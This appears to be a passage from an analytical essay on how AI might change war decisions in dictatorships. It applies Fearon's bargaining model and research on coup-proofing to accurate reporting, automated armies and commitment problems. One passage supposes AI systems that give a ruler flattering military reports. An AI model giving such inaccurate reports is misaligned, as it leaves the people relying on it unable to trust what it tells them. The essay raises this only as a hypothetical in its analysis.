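A false report causes war here only if it overstates the ruler's chances of winning by more than 0.2, the sum of the two sides' costs. A smaller exaggeration makes him bargain harder, and he may gain from it if the neighbour realizes he believes it. If war cost each side 0.3, the ruler who hears 0.6 would settle too. False reports about an army therefore do most harm when the ruler also expects a short war with low costs, as Saddam did in 1980.

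A neighbouring state could avoid a war by telling a ruler how weak his army is. But it would have the same reason to call the army weak if the army were strong, so the ruler learns nothing. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so.

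Fearon treats each state as a single actor, so his model has no officers who might mislead a ruler. He notes that the historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed false optimism partly on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men, and Fearon considers this irrational. But a ruler can reason well and still go to war by mistake if he trusts his officers' reports too much.

Even with perfect reports about both armies, the ruler would not know how much the neighbour wants to avoid war. Suppose he knows that his chance of winning is 0.3, but the neighbour's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The neighbour will then concede up to 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. A demand for 0.4 always succeeds. A demand for 0.7 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.2 to him, so it yields 0.45 on average. He therefore does better to demand 0.7 and accept an even chance of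 war. Saddam made this kind of mistake about American willingness to fight in 1990. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, concludes that uncertainty is necessary for such wars but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular one to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Who starts wars and who loses them

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships can punish a leader for a foolish war. In her account, civilian insiders, such as the senior members of a ruling party, are more sceptical of force than the officers in a junta, and personalist rulers face no effective group of either kind. In her data on conflicts between states in the second half of the twentieth century, civilian regimes with strong insiders started conflicts no more often than democracies did, while juntas and personalist regimes started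 them more often.

In *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks also finds that personalist rulers win the wars they start less often than party regimes do, and that some stay in power after all but the most serious defeats. Jost similarly finds that states with poorly connected advisers failed more often in the crises they started.

Personalist rulers might start more losing wars because they are badly informed, because nobody can stop them, or because violent and ambitious men are more likely to become personalist rulers. Weeks stresses the last two causes. Accurate reports would help only with the first. Researchers cannot separate the three causes by comparing types of regime, because all three often apply to the same ruler.

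Other scholars have asked whether the fear of a coup itself leads to conflict. Belkin and Schofer built an index of coup risk from a country's background conditions, reasoning that coups may be rare even in high-risk countries because rulers in danger take precautions. The index combines any coup attempt in the previous five years with the strength of civil society and the regime's legitimacy.

In *United We Stand?*, Belkin (2005) argues that vulnerable leaders use conflict abroad to set their own forces against each other, which lowers the risk of a coup. This reverses the usual idea that leaders start wars to unite their followers. A chapter written with Schofer tests the argument statistically with Cold War data, and other chapters apply it to Syria in the early 1970s and to Georgia under Eduard Shevardnadze.

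Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, used the same index to study which state in a pair started a dispute between 1962 and 2000. A country at the 80th percentile of coup risk was 72 percent more likely to start one than a country at the 20th. For disputes that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the difference was 150 percent.

The association weakened where rulers had divided their forces. Powell's coefficients imply that it disappears when the index of rival forces described earlier reaches about 1.9, just below the score of a state with two equal armies. He explains that a ruler who has protected himself has less need of a foreign quarrel, and that his divided army is less able to fight one. But the same coefficients link divided forces to more disputes where coup risk is low, which is partly consistent with Belkin's argument that divided forces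 and conflict go together.

Talmadge and Piplani find that long wars reduce the risk of a coup, so a ruler who fears one has a further motive to fight. Suppose, in the bargaining example, that he values this added safety at 0.25. His chance of winning is 0.3 and war costs him 0.1, so he will accept nothing below 0.45, while the neighbour still concedes at most 0.4. They fight, though both know his chance of winning. Fearon leaves such private benefits out of his model, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice.

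### Two changes that AI could bring

AI might give a ruler accurate reports, and it might free him from the threat of a coup. One change could happen without the other, and they affect his decisions differently.

| | Distorted reports | Accurate reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers could stage a coup** | He overrates an army that his precautions have weakened. Fear of his officers may restrain him or give him a reason for conflict. | He knows how weak his army is. Fear of his officers can still push him either way. |
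| **Officers could not stage a coup** | He overrates a stronger army, and no officer can refuse his orders or remove him. | He judges a stronger army correctly, and no officer can refuse his orders or remove him. |

A ruler who installed independent sensors but kept his officers would get accurate reports and still face the threat of a coup. If he instead replaced his officers with systems that produced flattering reports, he would be in the lower left of the table, with the most military power and the least correction. Removing the threat is harder than the table implies, because in most of the imagined armies somebody could still turn the forces against him.

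Officers restrain a ruler partly by making defeat more dangerous for him. Suppose his 0.1 cost of war comes entirely from the risk that his officers would overthrow him after a defeat. If he is told his chance of winning is 0.45, he will settle for 0.35 or more. Without officers to fear, his cost is zero and he will hold out for 0.45. If the neighbour will concede no more than 0.4, he goes to war. A ruler with no officers to fear therefore needs more accurate reports to avoid the same mistakes.

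It is harder to establish whether officers have restrained rulers in this way. In September 1938 a group of German officers planned to arrest Hitler if he ordered an attack on Czechoslovakia, but they dropped the plan when Britain and France agreed at Munich to give him the territory he wanted. Much of what historians know about the plan comes from survivors such as Franz Halder, who had reason to stress their opposition to Hitler. In 1994 Saddam sent troops to the Kuwaiti border despite his division commanders' warnings.

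Officers can also push for war. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Weeks's comparison suggests that a ruling group of officers is a weaker check on war than a ruling group of civilians. The government that follows a junta might be more peaceful if civilians who could remove the ruler replaced the officers, but replacing the officers with AI that obeyed one man would not have that effect.

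The loss would be small for a ruler like Saddam, who had already made it nearly impossible for his generals to refuse him. It would be greater in a party regime whose leader still has to worry about his colleagues and commanders. If he automated the army and took personal control of it, the party would lose its best means of removing him. He could become a personalist ruler in Weeks's sense, and the peaceful record of party regimes would then be a poor guide to his behaviour.

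### Whether a rival could tell

The neighbour in the example knew the ruler's true chance of winning, but after a reform it might not. Suppose the ruler's new army would win with probability 0.6, and he learns this from his new reporting systems. The neighbour remembers a weak army and a ruler whose generals lied to him, so it still puts his chance at 0.3. As before, the ruler demands at least 0.5, the neighbour offers at most 0.4, and they fight, but this time because the neighbour has misjudged the ruler's chance.

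A well-informed ruler and a deluded one would demand the same share, so the neighbour cannot tell from the demand which one it faces. It would concede a share of 0.5 if it thought the ruler's confidence had at least a one-in-three chance of being justified. His reputation for believing flattering reports may lead the neighbour to put the chance lower than that.

A ruler cannot persuade a rival state of his strength just by announcing it. Fearon shows that announcements with no expense or risk attached reveal nothing, because a weak state would make them too. Credible signals include expensive steps, such as mobilizing troops or basing them abroad, and some of these raise the risk of war. A leader can also make a public threat that his own side would punish him for abandoning, but a ruler whom nobody can punish loses this option. If he has used AI to free himself from dependence on his officers,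 he may be better informed than before but less able to prove what he knows.

A ruler whose army has improved could let a neighbour watch a realistic exercise, but that would expose his methods and weaknesses, and most rulers would refuse. AI may make improvements harder to detect, because satellite photographs let a neighbour count aircraft but do not show how good the software directing them is. A neighbour with good intelligence might still learn of the improvement, and the two sides could then settle on terms that reflect it.

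### The case for fewer wars

Some wars start or continue because a ruler misjudges his own army, and accurate reports would prevent at least some of them. They would matter most for a weak ruler who thinks he is strong, because if he knew the truth he would accept what his neighbour already offers. Accurate reports would also help after fighting began. In 2003, a better-informed Saddam might have saved his regime by asking for a ceasefire, if his enemy had been more willing to grant one.

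Ending the threat of coups would also remove the reasons for conflict that Belkin and Powell describe. If the association Powell found were wholly causal, moving a country from the 80th to the 20th percentile of coup risk would cut its chance of starting a dispute by about 42 percent.

However, that figure is a poor forecast for an automated dictatorship. Countries score low on the index largely because they have an active civil society and real competition for power, and a dictator with an AI army would have neither. He would also gain little from this change if he had already divided his forces, since the association disappears in countries with divided forces.

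More accurate military reports would not have prevented every mistaken war. Saddam could not have learned from accurate counts of Iraqi tanks that Khomeini would survive or that the United States would fight for Kuwait.

### The case for more wars

Bad information can also discourage a ruler from going to war. Accurate reports would remove the doubts that, in Wuthnow's view, give Xi a reason to avoid a major war. They would also let him choose units that were ready for an offensive, which would raise his actual chance of winning. In the bargaining model, he would then demand more, and war would follow only if his opponent did not recognize that his chance of winning had risen.

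A ruler who stops coup-proofing the army also alarms neighbouring states. *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, a dissertation on coups and conflict between states, argues that rulers face a second dilemma besides the guardianship dilemma, because strengthening an army makes surrounding states less secure and makes expansion and conflict more likely. Rulers who weaken their armies to protect themselves therefore also make their neighbours safer.

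The most serious danger may come before the new army is ready. Suppose the province yields 1 a year, each side loses 0.1 once if they fight, and the winner keeps the province for good. The ruler's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and will be 0.6 from next year. Over three years, the neighbour can expect 3 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 2.0 from attacking now. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, by taking the province's whole yield, and 0.9 over the next two years, because the ruler would then fight rather than accept less than 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 of the 2 the province yields in that time. The total is 1.9, so the neighbour attacks now.

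Both sides know every number in this example, so better information would not help. The ruler would promise to keep accepting a small share, but nothing would hold him to it once he was strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and considers it, along with private information, one of the two main ways rational states can end up at war. Robert Powell (2006) argues that such problems may explain wars that differences in information cannot.

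Whether the neighbour attacks depends on how much the ruler's chance is going to rise. If it were going to rise only to 0.4, waiting would be worth 2.3 to the neighbour, so it would not attack. If an army and its rivals all adopted AI slowly, nobody would have much reason to strike first. A ruler who replaced a weak officer corps within a year or two would give rivals more reason to attack, and would do so while his army was disorganized and most vulnerable.
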